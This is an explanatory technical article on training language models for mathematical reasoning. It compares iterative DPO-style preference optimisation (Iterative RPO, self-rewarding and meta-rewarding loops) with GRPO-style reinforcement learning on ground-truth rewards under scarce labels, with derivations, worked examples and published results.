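# Iterative preference optimisation compared with reinforcement learning on ground-truth rewards when training data are scarce

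## How the two training loops work

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its parameters define. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Later, they often train it on its own output. The model writes several answers to a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

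Both methods are common for problems with a definite final answer. Iterative preference optimisation pairs better answers from the model with worse ones, trains on a large set of these pairs, and repeats the process for a few rounds. Reinforcement learning on ground-truth rewards scores each answer by checking it against the known correct one, updates the model after each small batch, and samples the next batch from the updated model.

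Both training loops need problems, and scoring answers reliably usually requires the correct final answer to each problem, called its reference answer or label. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, cite clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where writing labels takes a lot of an expert's time. Which loop does better when labels are scarce is an empirical question, and the experiments on it are hard to understand without knowing how each loop works.

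### One cycle of each loop

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form of the preference loop, called Iterative RPO. In each round, the current model writes several answers to every training problem, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer. A program scores an answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each preference pair combines a correct answer, marked as chosen, with a wrong one, marked as rejected. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which writes the answers for the next round. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, they sampled 30 answers to each of about 7,500 problems, made 10 pairs per problem, and trained for at most 5,000 update steps. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct answers for each problem,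 in case the model had found none. All the other answers in a round's pairs come from the model as it was before that round's training began.

The reinforcement learning loop has the same three stages on a much shorter cycle. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced its best-known algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO takes a batch of problems, samples a group of answers to each, scores them, and calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. It then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage, lowers that of answers with a negative one, and moves on to the next batch. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update after each sampling stage. The older algorithm PPO needed a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward,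 whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a prediction.

The two loops differ in how often the newly trained model replaces the one that generates the answers, and in the formula that converts scores into parameter updates.

### From one objective to a loss on pairs

Both formulas start from the same goal:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

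Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ an answer that the model $\pi$ writes, and $r$ the reward. The second term is a penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has drifted from that of a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. (The reference model has nothing to do with reference answers; the two terms just happen to share a word.)

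This problem has an exact mathematical solution. The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so a model that is right a quarter of the time would reach about 48% at $\beta=1$ and about 71% at $\beta=0.5$. But the rescaling constant is a sum over every answer the model could write, which would take far too much computation. Reinforcement learning instead samples answers and gradually updates the model to increase the objective.

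Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found another way. They turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the problem. Two answers to one problem share it, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which answer $y_c$ beats answer $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Fitting the language model to observed preferences by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

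$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

At the start of a round of Iterative RPO, the model and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. This weight is $\beta$ times a factor that starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 5 in log-probability, the factor is 0.38 and the loss is 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster. Pang and colleagues added an NLL term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer.

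The two methods are less closely related than their common origin suggests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes in its derivation that the closed-form solution comes from optimising over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. The Bradley–Terry assumption also fits a program's verdicts badly. Under it, a correct answer with reward 1 should lose to a wrong one with reward 0 in about 27% of comparisons. A checking program ranks the correct answer first every time, so no finite reward gap fits the data, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem links a drop in the DPO loss to a given rise in expected reward.

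### From scores to advantages

GRPO keeps the scores as numbers. For answer $i$ in a group, with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of the answer gets this same advantage. A clipping rule, which GRPO inherits from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio on one batch, and the KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term.

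When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantage simplifies to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones therefore have a large effect on the update. For example, a single correct answer among 64 has an advantage of almost 8.

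Some versions drop the division by the standard deviation because dividing gives too much credit where the answers in a group hardly differ and too little where they differ a lot (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). The algorithm in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division but takes both the mean and the standard deviation across all problems in the batch. Hu and colleagues argue that statistics from four or eight answers are too noisy, and that dividing by them biases the estimate. Their second variant, "w/ Baseline", first subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the batch-wide standard deviation.

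### Four answers, one correct

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 15 and the model's four sampled solutions end with 15, 12, 12 and 18. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | Role in best-against-worst DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | +1.73 | chosen |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 | rejected |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 | unused |
| 18 | 0 | −0.58 | unused |

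GRPO uses all four answers. DPO commonly pairs the best answer with the worst. Here three answers are equally bad, so DPO picks one of them as the rejected answer and discards the other two.

That waste comes from the pairing rule and has little to do with the loss. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that with 0/1 rewards, and ignoring clipping, the GRPO gradient is a weighted average over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, built from the same differences as the DPO gradient. In the example, GRPO averages over three pairs, with 15 paired with each of the other answers. Iterative RPO can form the same three pairs because it reuses answers from the shorter list when that list runs out. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for groups of two, GRPO's reward signal reduces to pairwise comparison.

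The remaining difference is in weighting. GRPO weights a problem by the standard deviation of its rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.43 here and peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are correct. DPO weights a pair by how poorly the model still separates the preferred answer from the rejected one, regardless of the share of correct answers in the group.

If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every GRPO advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty still affects the update. DPO has no pair to train on, unless a human-written solution replaces the missing correct answer, as in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems in their DPO runs, which in one setting removed roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. The share of problems lost this way depends on group size as well as difficulty. If the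 model solves a problem 90% of the time, four answers will be all correct or all wrong about 66% of the time, but sixteen answers only about 19% of the time.

Plain Reinforce++ is an exception. If the problem above is in a batch with a second one on which all four answers are correct, five of the eight rewards are 1. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The second problem would give no training signal under GRPO, but here it pushes the model towards answers it already gives every time. Fang and colleagues, who trained with Reinforce++, write that uniform groups have zero advantage under both algorithms. By the formula in their appendix, that is true of Reinforce++ only if the entire batch is uniform. In the "w/ Baseline" variant, the second problem again gives no signal.

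### Who scores, and what the scores do

Neither update formula specifies where the rewards come from. Shao and colleagues divide every method in this family into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, so the reward function is separate from the algorithm. They used GRPO with a learned reward model to score answers, whereas the later DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with rewards that a program can check, a combination known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

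The comparison involves three ways of scoring answers. The first checks them against a reference answer. The other two are self-judged, meaning that the score comes from the model being trained and needs no reference answer. In rubric grading, the model marks its own answers using a written scale in the prompt. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has the model grade each of four answers out of five, then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and drops ties. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses the same grading prompt. Majority voting counts how often each final answer occurs and rewards responses that give the most common one. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs from the answers with the most and the fewest votes.

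Each scorer can be paired with either of the two updates. Three of these combinations are the baselines that Fang and colleagues compared with their own method, SeRL, and labelled I-RPO, SR-DPO and RL-GT.

| Scorer | DPO pairs, in rounds | Continual reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Iterative RPO; I-RPO | GRPO in DeepSeek-R1; RL-GT |
| Rubric grading | Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models; SR-DPO | |
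| Majority vote | Self-Consistency Preference Optimization | SeRL |

If everything else is equal, comparing methods within a row isolates the effect of the update, and comparing them within a column isolates the effect of the scorer. SR-DPO and RL-GT differ in both, so a gap between them could come from either. The combination in the empty cell is also workable. Mroueh mentions a reinforcement learning method that uses a language model as a judge inside the loop, though the judge need not be the model being trained.

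The scorer can favour a wrong answer over the correct one. In the example, 12 wins the vote with two of four. GRPO with majority-vote rewards would give both 12s an advantage of +1 and the correct 15 an advantage of −1. Prasad and colleagues' method would choose a 12 and reject either the 15 or the 18, but it would multiply the loss by the vote margin, here one out of four, so the mistake would carry a quarter of full weight.

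A "rule-based reward" still requires labelled data. In Fang and colleagues' definition, a program extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the ground truth, and Shao and colleagues likewise use "rule" for judging by the correctness of the answer. The rule can be elaborate (Lanchantin and colleagues used a toolkit that accepts 1/2 for 2/4), but it still needs a reference answer. Majority voting uses the same programmed comparison, with the most common answer in place of the reference answer. "Verifiable reward" is a broader term, and Mroueh lists three kinds: matching a known answer, running code against tests, and checking constraints such as format. A format check needs no reference answer, but it does not test whether the mathematics is right.

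### Three kinds of scarcity

"Scarce data" can mean that there are few problems to train on. Hu and colleagues ran one test with 30 training problems. When problems are few, both loops reuse the same ones repeatedly, so the model may memorise them, and each uniform group removes a noticeable part of the training set. Reference answers may still be available for every problem, so a shortage of problems is not in itself a reason to avoid a ground-truth reward.

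Data scarcity can also mean that reference answers are few while problems are plentiful or easy to generate. I-RPO and RL-GT cannot compute a reward without these answers, but the methods in the lower two rows of the grid still can. SeRL addresses both shortages. It starts from 500 seed problems, has the model write more in the same style, and scores the answers to the new problems by majority vote.

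Compute may also be scarce. Reinforcement learning needs fresh answers from the latest model before each update, whereas a DPO round can generate all its answers beforehand, in parallel on any available machines. Extra compute can partly make up for scarce data, because sampling more answers per problem leaves fewer groups in which every answer gets the same reward and makes majority votes more stable. The benefit depends on how answers are paired. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing the best answer with the worst stopped improving DPO as the number of samples grew. That result comes from general instruction-following tasks scored by a reward model, where extra samples make the highest and lowest scores more extreme. With 0/1 rewards, all correct answers score the same, as do all wrong ones, so more samples help mainly by making a hard problem more likely to yield a usable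 pair.

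## Preference pairs scored against reference answers

Iterative RPO takes every score from a reference answer, so it differs from reinforcement learning on ground-truth rewards only in how the scores change the model. Pang and colleagues published it in 2024. Their main results are now out of date because they trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model, on grade-school problems that far smaller models soon handled better. Researchers have continued to use and test the method. The I-RPO baseline in the SeRL study follows the same scheme, and later experiments have given conflicting results about one of the method's components, the NLL term.

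### Inside one round

On GSM8K, sampling 30 answers per problem and forming up to 10 pairs from them gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, was 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two. Pang and colleagues raised it hoping to still get enough wrong answers from a model that was by then mostly right. Each round trains the current model, using a frozen copy of it as the reference model. The next round samples new answers and uses none of the old pairs.

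The loss on each pair is the DPO loss plus the NLL term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and $\alpha$ is the weight of the term. The published runs on GSM8K used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

The reference model changes every round, so the penalty on drifting limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared moving and fixed reference models using Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while solving problems. After three rounds with a moving reference model, it scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. With the reference model fixed at the starting point, it scored 79.9% and 48.0%.

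### The GSM8K results

All the models below started as Llama-2-70B-Chat. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given solutions, using a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss and no rejected answers.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Supervised, on the human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Supervised, on the chosen answers of round 1 | 65.2 |
| DPO without the NLL term, on the pairs of round 1 | 61.8 |
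| The same, after supervised training on the chosen answers | 60.3 |
| Iterative RPO, one round | 73.1 |
| Iterative RPO, one round with twice the pairs | 74.8 |
| Iterative RPO, two rounds | 78.0 |
| Iterative RPO, three rounds | 81.1 |
| Iterative RPO, four rounds | 81.6 |

Supervised training on the chosen answers alone gained 9.6 points, and plain DPO gained 6.2. One round combining both gained 17.5, slightly more than the sum of the two. Pang and colleagues suggest that supervised training fell short because it raised the probability of the rejected answers almost as much as that of the chosen ones. Right and wrong solutions to the same word problem share much of their text, so a loss computed only on the right ones does little to separate them.

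Two ordinary rounds beat the control run with twice the pairs by 3.2 points, which supports the claim that the second round does more than add data. But the control used 20 pairs per problem instead of 10, with no mention of extra sampling, so the additional pairs may largely recombine the same 30 answers. A second round brings new answers, a new reference model and another full stretch of training, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

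The NLL term mattered less on some other tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 84.8% after one round with the term and 82.8% without it. On MATH the figures were 17.7% and 12.4%. The model had scored 12.5% on MATH before training, so plain DPO did not improve its score.

### Help beyond the reference answers

The GSM8K runs used human-written solutions as well as final answers. These solutions supplied the correct responses for problems the model never solved. Writing out this reasoning takes an expert far longer than giving a final number. The method doesn't require them. ARC has none, so Pang and colleagues dropped the questions on which no sampled answer was correct, and accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over three rounds. But they report no GSM8K run without the human solutions, so how much those contributed is unknown.

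They also tuned the loss weights, choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from four values each. In every round they held out 1,000 training problems to find the best stopping point, then retrained on all the training problems for that number of steps. This is sensible with 7,500 labelled problems, but SeRL starts from 500. Anyone working at that scale would have to guess the stopping point or choose it using a few dozen held-out problems.

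### Why a chosen answer can become less probable

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer loses probability. To see why this really happens, write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_c-g_r$. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to

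$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\;\propto\;\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\;\propto\;g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2$$

The term $g_c\cdot g_r$ is large when the same parameter changes raise the probability of both answers, as we would expect when two solutions set up a problem the same way and differ only because one makes a late mistake. Suppose the chosen answer's gradient has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8, so that $g_c\cdot g_r$ is 1.2. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes by −0.2 and the rejected answer's by −1.05. The gap widens by 0.85, as the loss requires, but both answers become less probable. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement.

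Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this outcome "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it even when they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. In their theory, the cause is similarity between the network's internal representations of the two answers in a pair. The similarity score they derive has the same form as the condition above. It is the inner product of the two answers' representations minus the squared norm of the chosen answer's representation.

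When training lowers the probability of the chosen answer, whether this does harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In one of their tests, training a model to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Mathematics leaves more room for benign displacement because a problem has many correct solutions. In experiments by Pang and colleagues on GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers, yet accuracy rose by 6.2 points. A drop in that probability is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the model is getting worse.

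More training on the same pairs is unlikely to reverse the fall in the chosen answers' probability. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point to a reason in the loss, which approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

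### What the NLL term changes

The NLL term trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer, regardless of its margin over the rejected one. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) derives the term from the goal of widening the margin while keeping the average log-probability of the chosen answers above a set level. With this term, the chosen answers became more probable during training on GSM8K, as intended.

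Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the NLL term's push on the chosen answer is at least ten times as strong as DPO's, and they warn of overfitting and drift away from the reference model. However, their calculation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas Iterative RPO divides it by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, the NLL push is then $1/200=0.005$, while DPO's push at the start of a round is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, ten times as strong.

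Even so, the NLL term's small push can decide whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 1.5, the chosen answer's probability rises once the push on it exceeds the push on the rejected answer by 20%. At the start of the round the excess is only 10%, so the probability falls. But DPO's push weakens as the pair separates, while the NLL push stays constant. By the time the gap in log-probability has grown by 11, DPO's push has halved and the excess has reached 20%, so the chosen answer's probability starts to rise partway through the round. On this arithmetic, longer training gives the NLL term more influence.

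Dividing by length gives each token of a short answer more weight than each token of a long one, and Lanchantin and colleagues observed that the term can favour shorter answers as a result. Another remedy is to remove the most similar pairs before training. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, this worked better than adding a supervised term, but it discards pairs, which is a drawback when there are few problems.

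### Later experiments found no benefit

Pang and colleagues called the NLL term crucial, but adding it made the final model worse in Xiong and colleagues' three-round training of Gemma-1.1-it-7B. Accuracy was 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH without the term, and 81.7% and 49.5% with it. With the term, accuracy peaked in the second round. The run without the term produced the better model even though it gave the chosen answers lower probability. Partway through the third round, their average log-probability was −166 without the term and −126 with it.

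Two studies from 2025 point the same way. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran iterative DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, with a program checking the answers. The results in their code repository, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, show an average over five benchmarks of 46.2% with the term and 47.0% without. A gap that small could be chance: the version with the term was ahead on one benchmark, behind on two and level on two. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit either when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from a frequently refreshed model. That finding carries some weight because several of them had also worked on Iterative RPO. (The two negative results from Xiong's and Zhang's teams are not independent, as they share authors too.)

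| Study | Starting model | Training compared | Without NLL (%) | With NLL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | one round | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-it-7B, 100 steps of supervised training | one round | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-it-7B, three full passes of supervised training | three rounds | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | several rounds | 47.0 | 46.2 |

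(The last row is the five-benchmark average; the others are GSM8K accuracy.)

Xiong and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the starting models. Their main runs began after supervised training on 510,000 worked solutions, while Llama-2-70B-Chat had no such training. When they cut the supervised stage to 100 steps, the NLL term helped. On this view, the NLL term makes up for missing supervised training, so it does not help a model that has already had plenty.

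In the GSM8K table, supervised training on the chosen answers raised Llama's accuracy to 65.2%, and plain DPO then lowered it to 60.3%. This seems to conflict with the explanation above, because preparation did not make the NLL term unnecessary. But that control reused pairs sampled from the original chat model, so DPO was no longer training on the current model's own answers. Xiong and colleagues found that fresh samples and small steps both limit the fall in the chosen answers' probability. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ their model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps, while plain DPO worked well at $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$. The Llama runs used $7\times10^{-7}$. Learning rates don't transfer neatly between models, but plain DPO may have done badly on Llama partly because the steps were too large.

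The number of rounds could also explain why the results differ. Both comparisons that favour the NLL term cover a single round, and nobody ran Iterative RPO for four rounds without it. Resampling partly replaces the term, because an answer that has lost most of its probability will rarely be among the next round's chosen answers. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute their null result to the chosen answers' probability never falling much. The term may also do more harm with each round, because it keeps concentrating probability on answers that the model already gives. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this loss of variety hurt their later rounds.

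None of these experiments varies the starting model and the number of rounds separately, so the two explanations cannot be separated. The term looks most useful in a first round on an unprepared model, and there is little reason to expect it to help much once sampling is frequent and the learning rate is low.

### Why the gains shrink

The four rounds on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The last gain is about seven of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be due to chance.

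This is partly because a problem that the model always solves yields no pairs, so the method has less to train on as the model improves. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, 30 samples have only a 26% chance of including a wrong answer to pair. On ARC, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, as more questions produced no wrong answer. They took 20 pairs per question, so if every usable question supplied all 20, only about 250 of the 7,700 training questions still yielded pairs in the third round.

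A shortage of pairs can't fully explain the shrinking gains. On GSM8K, the higher temperature and the human solutions helped keep the number of pairs between 55,000 and 60,000. On MATH, the number held at about 75,000 per round and the model still failed four in five test problems, yet the gains fell from 5.2 points to 2.2 and then to 0.9.

Loss of variety probably explains some of this. In the Gemma runs, the share of correct samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, while the answers became more alike. Xiong and colleagues countered this by drawing 10 of the 30 samples from the previous round's model. Without that mixture, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round and finished at 49.5% instead of 51.2%. They also used a different third of their 60,000 problems in each round, and the third round gained more than the second on both benchmarks. Many of those problems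 were rewordings of the same 15,000 originals, so even reworded problems may help, but the mixture of samples could also explain the larger third-round gain.

The gains from training also seem to be limited. When Xiong and colleagues allowed more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models solved about the same number of problems. Training had made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve occasionally, but it had enabled the model to solve few new ones.

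Sampling more answers per problem makes some hard problems usable again, with mixed results. For Gemma, increasing the number of samples from 6 to 12 raised MATH accuracy from 49.2% to 51.2%, but increasing it to 30 brought no further gain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found no gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 16 tripled the usable pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, while average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%.

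Their explanation is that successes after many attempts are often lucky. Human experts reread solutions whose final answers had passed the check. They found flaws in 28% of these solutions on problems where two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a fail, and in 49% on problems that took five to eight attempts. Rao and colleagues were promoting a rival method that samples less, but the weakness they describe comes from checking only final answers, so reinforcement learning on the same reward shares it. GRPO may be affected more, because it gives its largest advantage to a rare success on a hard problem.

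## Scores the model gives its own answers

When there are no reference answers, scoring takes the fewest resources if the model scores its own answers, either by grading them against a rubric or by majority voting. Both methods can reinforce the model's mistakes, but majority voting has worked better in mathematics.

### Teaching a model to grade

Yuan and colleagues introduced their rubric-grading loop in 2024 with Llama 2 70B, so their absolute scores are now only of historical interest. They first trained the base model on 3,200 human-written replies to chat prompts and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model justify and score replies that people had already ranked, then kept the results where the scores matched the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4, which was so common that it would have skewed the judge.

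The grading prompt gives a reply up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. No point depends explicitly on the answer being correct. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of reply pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using a prompt that described the five grades as separate categories. Training on grading examples raised agreement with the first prompt to 78.7%.

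In each round, the model graded every reply three times, and Yuan and colleagues used the average grades to build the pairs. This gave 3,964 pairs in the first round of DPO and 6,942 in the second. Without the grading examples, most scores were 4, and the many ties left only 541 and 429 usable pairs.

### Better at chat, no better at mathematics

The paper counts the initial supervised training as the first of three iterations, so only two of them are rounds of DPO.

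| Stage | Chat win rate (%) | Judge's agreement with people (%) | Average reply length | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial supervised training | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 | 60.3 |
| First DPO round | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 | 59.3 |
| Second DPO round | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 | 57.7 |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat prompts on which GPT-4 compares the model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model improved at chat and became a slightly better judge, even though the DPO rounds added no new grading examples. But its replies more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the higher win rate.

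There was no clear gain in mathematics. The model solved about 34 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, which could be chance. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, its mathematics score rose from 3.05 to 3.50, still far below its scores for writing and the humanities.

Iterative RPO, by contrast, gained 26 points on GSM8K with a chat model of the same family and size. But Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training problems, while Yuan and colleagues trained on chat prompts, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse rubric grading is than checking against reference answers. To test rubric grading fairly in mathematics, researchers would have to train on mathematics problems.

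### Grading one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a method that judges each step of a solution with a baseline that grades the whole answer against a rubric. (They are a different team from the one behind *Online-DPO-R1*.)

They judged steps because of a trial with GPT-4o. Its scores for whole solutions agreed with human judgement only 32% of the time, while its choices between two candidate steps agreed 88%. The gap between these figures overstates the advantage of comparing steps, since guessing between two options would already give 50% agreement.

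In this method, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with each other. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step in a preference pair, the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step, and the solution continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, the search goes back one step. Training applies the ordinary DPO loss to single steps, given the problem and the steps so far. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 problems.

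The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Model and grading | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Grading whole answers helped little even with mathematics problems, so the choice of prompts doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Grading individual steps worked better, but the average gains overstate the improvement because two of the six benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. For the 7B model, six extra correct answers on those two benchmarks account for 2.8 points of the 4.4-point average gain. On the much larger MATH benchmark, the 7B model gained 3.8 points and the 72B model gained 1.0.

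The method also depends on outside supervision. To create training examples for judging steps, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual reasoning steps, and used OpenAI's o1 to write the judgements. They kept only the judgements that matched the separate model's. Initial training on these examples and on worked solutions that o1 had divided into steps raised the 7B model's average from 36.1% to 51.3%, far more than the self-rewarding rounds added. The judge's accuracy barely changed over the DPO rounds, going from 92.8% to 92.2%.

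### Training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* addresses a different weakness. The original loop trains the model only on its answers, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. The paper gives the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two gradings of one reply and picks the better one. The model then trains on the winning and losing gradings as a preference pair. These pairs come from the replies whose grades varied most.

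Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for reply length, from 22.9% to 39.4%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length controls reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the first method scored 29.1% and the ordinary loop 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Mathematics was among the categories that barely improved.

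The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of replies for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the final judge matched that preference 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model and 50% expected from guessing.

The meta-judge also became biased toward high scores. When two gradings gave different scores, it picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The last two rounds therefore trained the model only on answers.

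### How grading errors build up

A model that misapplies a formula is likely to mark the same mistake as correct when it grades its own answers. Averaging several gradings doesn't help much, because it cancels random errors but leaves the errors that the gradings share. DPO then makes the flawed answer more probable, so it appears more often in the next round's samples, and a judge with nearly the same parameters gives it a high score again. After the initial training, the loop receives no outside information that could correct the mistake.

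Length can build up in the same way. If the judge grades long replies slightly higher, the chosen replies are longer on average, and the next model writes longer replies. The Meta-Rewarding method counters this by choosing the shortest reply among those with nearly the best score and rejecting the longest among those with nearly the worst. Without this rule, replies in the fourth round averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

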